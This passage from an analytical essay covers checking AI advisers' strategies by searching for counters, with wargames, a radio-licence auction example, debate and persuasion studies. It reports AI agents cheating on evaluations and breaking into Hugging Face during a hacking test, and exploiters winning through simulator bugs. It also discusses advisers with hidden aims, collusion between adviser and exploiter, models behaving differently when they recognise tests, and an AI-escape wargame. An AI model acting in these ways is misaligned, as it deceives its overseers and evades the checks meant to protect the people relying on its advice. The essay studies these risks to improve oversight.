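The US Marine Corps is about to try a fully automated version. Marine Corps University announced its Mindgame tournament in October 2026, and play is due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that people will play the commercial wargame Command Professional Edition against an AI opponent from the company Strategy Robot. According to the official announcement, the opponent uses computational game theory to generate and adapt its plans, with no predetermined playbook.

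The game has two scenarios, one between carrier strike groups and one with drone swarms. Players may face the AI repeatedly, according to MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* (2026), and must complete at least five games in each scenario. Their final score combines the averages of their five best results in each.

Repeated play makes the tournament a better test of the AI than AlphaStar's anonymous games were, because people can look for weaknesses and come back to use them. The scoring encourages this, since someone who loses 15 games while experimenting and then wins five with a trick scores as well as someone who wins all 20. The standings alone will therefore be a poor guide to how often the AI loses, and the full record of games would be much more useful. The tournament will provide less evidence about human plans, since nothing in the announcement suggests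 that Strategy Robot will train its AI against any particular player's strategy.

A win will also depend on Command's rules. Designers can at least base the rules for a battle between ships on known ranges, speeds and weapon tests, but they have no equivalent data for a political crisis.

### Crises and the choice of objective

League and Dawson (2026), in War on the Rocks, describe a crisis game in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. League and Dawson expected escalation because of other researchers' experiments. In the first version, the states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players set their own goals in both versions. When League and Dawson instead gave Red an explicit objective,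 to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were launched.

League and Dawson contrast this with a study by Kenneth Payne, who found tactical nuclear use in 95% of his simulations. They played each version only a few times, but chance probably doesn't explain the difference. If every run had a 95% chance of nuclear use, two runs in a row without it would happen about once in 400 attempts.

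The small number of runs does matter for explaining the difference. League and Dawson suspect that escalation depends on the game's objectives. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed training data, which covers coercion and nuclear strategy well but de-escalation poorly. Payne's players also had specified goals and chose from a menu of moves, while League and Dawson's could write any move they liked. League and Dawson acknowledge they can't tell which of these differences mattered. A menu can easily leave out the compromise that would have ended the crisis, so missing moves are as plausible a cause of escalation as the objective.

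Running the same model many more times wouldn't settle it, because every run would share the model's biases. League and Dawson want researchers to vary the models, prompts and rules, and to calibrate the results against something outside the model.

Their result is a particular problem for exploiters, because an exploiter always has an explicit objective. If Red's payoff counts territory but not deaths, an exploiter playing Red will use nuclear weapons whenever doing so gains territory. Blue's plan would then fail the test because of an opponent whose payoff ignores its own destruction. A large penalty for nuclear use would fix that, but the size of the penalty determines how far Red will go, and choosing it takes the same judgment about governments that the exploiter was meant to replace.

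### AI players and human players

Direct comparisons with people give some idea of how far language models can stand in for a human opponent. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and gave the same decisions to language models. The experts and the models largely agreed in broad terms but chose significantly different individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' simulated discussions between players were unrealistically harmonious. Whether the models' instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. These models are now old, and newer ones may follow such descriptions better.

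A language model may also be a poor choice when the tester wants the most dangerous opponent. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports on a German project that simulated fights between fleets of uncrewed vessels, where tactics from language models usually lost to those from specialised AI agents. If a plan has survived attacks only from a language model, the tester has reason to try a trained opponent before trusting it.

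Sceptics doubt that AI players belong in these games at all. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that professional wargames exist to model human decisions, and that designers often care more about how players reach a decision than about who wins. Human players have grudges and preferences, and they forget things. They also treat survival as their real goal, whereas a language model pursues whatever goal it is given. In a matrix wargame, which is open-ended, players propose actions and argue about the effects. Cohen doubts that a language model will ever be able to play one as an expert would.

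League and Dawson reply that AI players should meet the standard of human players, who are also biased and inconsistent, rather than a standard of perfection. They also expect future decisions to involve teams of people and AI systems, which would make AI players worth studying in their own right.

Cohen's objection is strong against using AI players to forecast what a government will do, but weaker against exploiters, which don't have to resemble people. Her point about victory still applies fully to exploiters, because they pursue only their payoff.

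### Attacking the score

An exploiter learns from the score that the simulator reports, which may differ from the real payoff. If $v(s,c)$ is what strategy $s$ would really earn against counter-strategy $c$, the simulator reports

$$\hat{v}(s,c) = v(s,c) + \varepsilon(s,c),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the simulator's error. The exploiter looks for whatever makes $\hat{v}$ as low as possible. It can do this by finding a real weakness in the strategy, or by finding a place where the error is large and in its favour.

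Suppose a naval simulator has a bug that reloads a ship's missiles whenever the ship crosses the edge of the map. The bug might hardly matter in a million ordinary games, and a human player who noticed it would probably report it. An exploiter that found it by chance would win more often, so it would learn to fight along the edge of the map and would then beat almost any plan.

When an exploiter can win through a simulator error, its winnings are no longer a lower bound on the strategy's real exploitability, as they are in exact games. Replaying the win no longer confirms the weakness either, because the error will recur. The earlier calculations assumed that an exploiter never reports a weakness that isn't there. Suppose instead that it finds a real weakness 80% of the time when there is one, and wins through a simulator error 30% of the time when there isn't. A win then raises a 50% probability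 of a weakness to about 73%, rather than to 100%.

Simulator errors can also favor the strategy under test. If an adviser developed its plan in the same simulator, the plan may depend on the reloading bug, and it will look robust if the exploiter never finds a way to counter endless missiles.

Recent AI systems do cheat on the tests used to score them. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR had to decide what counted as a legitimate success before it could report a single number.

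Cohen cites a more alarming case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Nobody had included attacking another company among the test's moves, but the agents could do it anyway.

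Even Go leaves some room for dispute about the score. Human players normally agree on which stones are dead before they count, so they would probably have awarded KataGo many of the games it lost to its first exploiter by passing too early. A wargame leaves far more room for dispute. If players may write any move they like and a language model decides what happens, an exploiter could learn which phrases win favourable rulings. For example, the judge might almost always accept a fleet commander's claim to have achieved complete surprise.

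## Checking an AI adviser's strategy by searching for counters

Suppose a ministry wants to sell ten radio licences and asks an AI system how to run the auction. The system recommends a set of rules and gives reasons that sound convincing, but it knows far more about auctions than the officials do. They could ask it for more reasons, or they could simulate the auction and train exploiters to look for bidding strategies that take advantage of the rules.

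No study reported here has tested that whole procedure on real strategic advice. Researchers have tested parts of it in games, and have tested debate, the main alternative, mostly on questions with known answers.

### How easily AI persuades people

An independent check is useful because an adviser's reasons may persuade people even when the advice is bad. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how persuasive AI systems and skilled people are in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, first released in June 2026 and since revised.

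Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a person arguing for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research, but AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional fundraisers by about 7p.

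AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Officials who read a long and fluent argument for an auction rule could easily have the same trouble noticing false claims.

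The experiments don't show that an AI adviser can talk people into a bad strategy. Opinions about policy depend partly on values, so a change of opinion wasn't necessarily a mistake. The AI systems had instructions to persuade, the participants had little at stake, and a ministry would take longer than 14 minutes and consult other people. The effect also mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again, typically ten months later.

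Studies of advice have more mixed results. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decide without advice. Participants found the chatbots more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donated about the same amount in all three conditions. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that AI recommendations did change how 400 South Korean workers divided up a pension portfolio. Those who revised their choices typically made about half the recommended change. Two leading AI models had given substantially different recommendations from identical information, and people moved towards whichever one they received. So people follow AI advice only in part, and they don't reliably filter it for quality.

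### The procedure, step by step

1. Make the advice specific enough to play out. "Encourage competition" is too vague to simulate. The adviser has to specify who may bid, what bidders can see, when the bidding stops, and what the ministry does with a licence nobody wants. If the adviser will conduct a negotiation itself, testers can freeze the model and its instructions and treat the model as the strategy. People still have to judge whether officials would stick to the specific version, because a plan they would abandon under pressure is not the plan they tested.

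2. Fix the opponents, moves and payoffs before the search. In the auction, testers must decide whether one exploiter may control several bidders. If it can't, it will never discover a bidding ring, a group of bidders who agree not to compete with each other. They must also choose its objective. An exploiter that only wants to hurt the ministry will have its bidders refuse to bid, which ruins every rule equally, so it makes more sense to reward it for the bidders' profits. This step needs the most human judgment, and it is where simulator errors get in. Doing it first stops people who like the plan from declaring a damaging counter illegitimate once they have seen it.

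3. Train or prompt exploiters. Testers can ask a language model for ways to beat the rules, which takes minutes, or train an exploiter over many thousands of simulated auctions. Training is more expensive, but it can find counters through trial and error that no model or person would have suggested. People choose the methods and the budget, and they plant known flaws to estimate the detection rate.

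4. Replay the best counters. Testers should run each one in fresh simulated auctions to rule out luck, and preferably in a second simulator that another team wrote, in case the counter depends on a bug. This takes little judgment, although somebody has to study the bids and work out what the exploiter is doing.

5. Have people judge whether each counter is feasible. Could five telephone companies form this ring, keep it secret, and stop their own members from cheating? Competition lawyers and former bidders can say something useful about that. The question is easier than "Will this auction work?" because it concerns one sequence of events that they can read from start to finish. But wishful thinking can return here. If the reviewers reject a move as impossible, testers should remove it from the simulator for every rule under comparison and search again.

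6. Revise the strategy and search again with fresh exploiters. An old exploiter may keep attacking a weakness that the revision has fixed, while a new one may find another, as happened with the simulated robots and KataGo. People decide how much ordinary performance to give up for protection, and when to stop.

A good way to test the procedure would be to give officials many recommendations, half with planted flaws, and compare how many of the flawed ones they accept after reading the adviser's case, after watching a debate, and after seeing an exploiter's best counters.

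The closest example in these sources is a single informal chess game. In *Deception Chess*, a player received advice from three people, one honest and two who wanted him to lose. He beat a chess program, but at the end he gave a 70% probability that one of the liars was the honest adviser. On move 21, the honest adviser recommended a queen move, and one of the liars privately agreed that it was clearly best. To win the player's trust, the liar argued against it, inventing a worry that the opponent could trap the queen. A chess engine later searched the possible replies and found that the opponent really could have trapped it, which both advisers had missed. However, the gap in skill between the player and his advisers was small, and one game proves very little.

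### Choosing between two auction rules

Say the adviser recommends rule A, an open auction in which everyone watches the prices rise. The alternative, rule B, takes sealed bids. In simulations with honest bidders, A earns the ministry 100 and B earns 94. Exploiters that control several bidders then look for a profitable ring. Under A, the members use early bids to signal which licences they want, and they punish anyone who bids for another member's licence. Under B, members can cheat on each other in secret, so the ring does less damage. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

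| | Honest bidders | Best ring found |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 100 | 70 |
| Rule B | 94 | 88 |

If $p$ is the probability of a ring, B earns more on average when

$$94(1-p) + 88p > 100(1-p) + 70p,$$

which simplifies to $24p > 6$, or $p > 25\%$. The exploiter has found the ring and measured the damage, but it can't supply $p$. It formed a ring because the testers rewarded it for doing so, and real companies also have to think about prison, fines and whether they trust each other. The ministry has to estimate $p$ from past auctions, the competition authority's records and people who know the industry.

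The exploiter has still made the ministry's problem easier. The officials began with a general question about auction design and now mainly need to know whether a ring is more or less than 25% likely. They don't need a precise answer if everyone they ask says 5%, or if everyone says 60%.

The 25% figure assumes that a ring is equally likely under both rules. Since rings are more profitable under A, they are probably more common there. If nobody would form a ring under B, B is better whenever the probability of a ring under A exceeds 20%.

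B's 88 is also only the worst result the search found. If a stronger exploiter could push B down to 80, the threshold would rise to 37.5%. If it fell to 70, A would be at least as good whatever the probability. The ministry should therefore search at least as hard for counters to B as for counters to A, even though the adviser recommended A. Otherwise B might look safer only because it was tested less thoroughly.

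Suppose the adviser revises rule A by adding high minimum prices. The new rule, C, earns 98 from honest bidders because a licence occasionally goes unsold. The old ring, still bidding as it did under A, holds C to 90. C beats B in both cases, so if the ministry stopped testing here, it would reject B without estimating $p$. A fresh exploiter trained against C finds a different ring that holds it to 79. With that result, A is the best rule if $p$ is below about 18%, C is best between about 18% and 31%, and B is best above that.

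A ministry that refuses to estimate $p$ can choose B, the rule with the best worst case. That choice is safe if the search was good, but it costs 6 whenever the bidders are honest. The ministry again has to decide whether the protection is worth 6.

### Debate as an alternative

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. A debater could attack rule A by describing the ring in words, without a simulator. It could also raise issues that a payoff leaves out, such as whether the auction is fair to small companies. But the judge has to decide whether the argument is right, while an exploiter's counter comes with a result that people can reproduce.

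Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Human judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where a single copy argued for one of the statements and answered questions, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

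These results support using some kind of opponent, but judges were still wrong about 42% of the time after a debate. The results also varied when other AI models were the judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The ministry is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison for anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Earlier experiments found that judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But those consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the experiments probably overstate the danger of listening to an adviser that is usually right and trying to help.

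In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did not force any model to defend the wrong side. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did much less checking once they had seen the critic's response, treating its objection as evidence in itself.

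An exploiter could help with that last problem, because the simulator carries out the check. A judge with access to the simulator can watch a ring cut revenue to 70 instead of taking the claim on trust. She still has to check whether the ring is feasible, and debate would be useful for that. One AI system could argue that the companies would keep their agreement and another that it would collapse, both citing the simulated bids as evidence.

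The best length for such a debate is unclear. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave most of the benefit and that rebuttals made no measurable difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train models, found that more rounds helped when the judge was weak. A ministry judging auction experts is probably closer to the weak judge, though neither study tested strategic advice.

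Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can mislead the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that the framing of true evidence can change how a judge interprets it and influence her later decisions. An adviser might truthfully say that rule A keeps "70% of its revenue under the worst attack we found", which may reassure an official who hasn't heard that rule B keeps 94%. Officials should therefore see the payoff table and the replayed counters themselves rather than rely on the adviser's summary.

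*LLM Wardens* (2026) tests a different safeguard, in which a second model follows a conversation and privately warns the person when the first model may be manipulating them. This could help if the adviser is dishonest, but it would help less if an honest adviser had overlooked the ring.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the success rate of oversight changes as the overseen system gets stronger. When that system is 400 points above its overseer on a general Elo scale, a lead that normally means winning about 91% of contests, the estimated success rate is 51.7% in debate and 9.4% in a wargame. A judge who tossed a coin would be right in half of all debates, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing, and the difference between the two figures doesn't show that debate is the better method.

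The wargame is also a poor substitute for an exploiter test. One language model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays the monitor trying to stop it. A third narrates and decides after five rounds whether the AI escaped. The game doesn't test whether an AI could carry out the escape it describes. Nobody trains an exploiter against a fixed plan, so 9.4% isn't an estimate of how well the procedure above would work.

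### Hidden aims and unexploitable search

An exploiter looks for ways to lower the payoff that people have defined, so it can miss harm that doesn't affect that payoff. Suppose 20 versions of rule B earn the same revenue and resist rings equally well, but ten of them favour one company through the order in which the licences go on sale. An adviser that secretly wanted this company to win could always recommend one of those ten, and no exploiter test would reveal the bias.

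*Unexploitable search*, a proposal from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, addresses this kind of problem. Here "exploitable" refers to the risk that the adviser exploits its freedom to choose among equally good answers, whereas "exploitability" refers to an opponent exploiting the strategy.

The proposed remedy is a game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Bob secretly picks a category of answers, for example "auctions that sell the northern licences first". Alice then gives her answer and wins if it falls outside Bob's category. If it falls inside, Bob wins as long as he can produce a roughly equally good answer outside the category. If Alice tends to favour certain answers, Bob can pick a category that contains them. With unlimited computing power, her equilibrium strategy is to choose at random among all the equally good answers, with equal probability.

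The proposal assumes that near every harmful answer there is a harmless one of similar visible quality. If so, at least half of Alice's answers would be harmless. That guarantee is weak for a ministry holding one auction, which could still have a 50% chance of being rigged. It would be more useful if the adviser designed hundreds of auctions, because the adviser couldn't favour the same company every time.

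A commenter on the proposal objected that Bob could also target categories of harmless answers, which might force Alice to give harmful answers half the time even if she would otherwise never do so. A respondent replied that the two cases aren't symmetrical, because harmful categories are harder to satisfy all at once without the answer becoming visibly bad. But the respondent also conceded that the game needs a very strong assumption to prevent harm when a single failure would be a disaster, and doubted that this assumption holds for hidden flaws in code.

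The proposal reports no experiments. Its author would gain confidence from one test: train a model to write insecure code, then train it on the game and see whether insecure code becomes as rare as it was originally. In the meantime, the ministry can take the simpler step of recording each company's profit in the simulations along with its own revenue, and asking why the adviser chose a rule that helps one company when an equally good rule doesn't. This would reveal the bias in the example, but only because somebody thought to measure the companies' profits.

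### When adviser and exploiter share the same gaps

If two agents come from a model with the same hidden aims, they might cooperate, as Alice and Bob might, and an exploiter built on the adviser's model might hold back. Even without hidden aims, the exploiter and adviser may overlook the same things. If the adviser never considered that early bids can serve as signals, an exploiter that is just a prompted copy of the adviser may not consider it either.

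An exploiter's detection rate on planted flaws can overstate its chance of finding flaws that the adviser misses. Suppose testers plant 100 flaws in different auction rules and the exploiter finds 80. The adviser reviews the same rules and spots 70 of the flaws. The exploiter finds 68 of those 70 but only 12 of the 30 that the adviser missed. The adviser would never have recommended rules with flaws it could see, so the relevant detection rate is 12 in 30, or 40%. At that rate, a search that finds nothing would lower a 50% probability of a serious weakness to about 38%, compared with 17% if the rate were 80%. Testers should therefore measure exploiters on flaws that the adviser has missed.

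Using a model from another company as the exploiter may help, but it could still share the adviser's weaknesses. The attack on KataGo, for example, also worked on other Go programs. The shared weakness helped the tester in that case, but an exploiter with the same weakness as the adviser will miss the counter, and the test result won't show that it missed anything.

The best approach is probably to train the exploiter, not just prompt it, as Piche and colleagues did with the small model that learned to lie about rock-paper-scissors. That works only if the exploiter tries the relevant move often enough during training to learn that it succeeds.

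People can also fill some of the gaps, especially if they work independently. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weighted voting by groups of human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even when more judges were added. When a group of similar AI judges discussed a question, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one. The opposite happened in more varied groups. A ministry that wants several opinions on whether a ring is feasible should therefore choose varied reviewers and collect their views before they talk to each other.

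### Learning to pass the test

If developers train an adviser against a known set of exploiters, it may learn strategies that beat those exploiters and fail against others. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes between using a checking system to supply the training signal, which gives the main system a direct incentive to fool it, and using it only for evaluation, which makes the incentive weaker. Some incentive remains when people use the evaluation results to change the training or decide whether to stop it, just as researchers can overfit to a test set without training on it.

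The revision step creates similar pressure, even if nobody retrains the adviser. Suppose the adviser submits ten auction rules in turn, all with a serious weakness, and each search has an 80% chance of finding it. If the searches fail independently, at least one of the ten rules will pass about 89% of the time. The ministry might then adopt that rule and truthfully report that an exploiter with an 80% detection rate had found nothing wrong with it.

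Testers can guard against this by counting the rejected versions and running a larger search on the final one, using exploiters that played no part in the revisions. They should also keep those exploiters away from the adviser's developers. An exploiter becomes less useful as a held-out opponent each time its results influence the strategy, so testers have to keep spending compute on training new ones.

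An adviser that will act for the ministry in live negotiations might recognise a simulation and behave differently in it. Where possible, it is safer to have the adviser write down a complete strategy and to test that, because a written strategy, such as an auction rule, can't recognise that it is being tested.

### Decisions that happen only once

The ministry can replay a simulated auction as often as it likes, but it will hold the real one only once, so it can't go back and try rule B. If the real auction raises 72, the officials won't know whether there was a bidding ring or the companies just didn't want the licences very much.

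This objection applies to human judgment too, since an expert who recommended rule A would learn just as little from one disappointing auction. Officials can learn more by tracking the results of many decisions. They could run the procedure on old auctions with known results and see how often the rules it rejected did badly. They would have to disguise the old cases, as Green and Armstrong did with some of their conflicts, because the adviser has probably read about the famous ones.

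The exploiter may also have practised against rule A in a hundred thousand simulated auctions, while the companies get one attempt at the real one. If the strategy is a secret negotiating plan, the exploiter's best counter may therefore be far more damaging than anything the other side could prepare. The gap is smaller for public auction rules, because the ministry has to publish them in advance and any company with enough money can build its own simulator and run the same search.

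### The cost of searching

A larger prize gives opponents a reason to search harder for counters, so the tester has to search harder too. Bidders for a few taxi permits probably won't train AI systems to beat the auction, but bidders for national radio licences might. In that case, the tester would learn little from a small-budget search about what those bidders could find.

A search is also worth more when the stakes are higher. Suppose the ministry would have used rule A, and the probability of a ring is 40%. Rule A earns 88 on average and rule B earns 91.6, so discovering the ring and switching to rule B is worth 3.6 units. If one unit is £10 million, the gain is £36 million, which easily justifies a £1 million search. If one unit is £10,000, the gain is £36,000, and the officials would do better to ask a language model for likely counters and check the best few by hand.

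This calculation works less well for a military crisis. The stakes are far higher, but so is the cost of building a simulator that allows the important moves, and past some point spending more may not improve the simulator.
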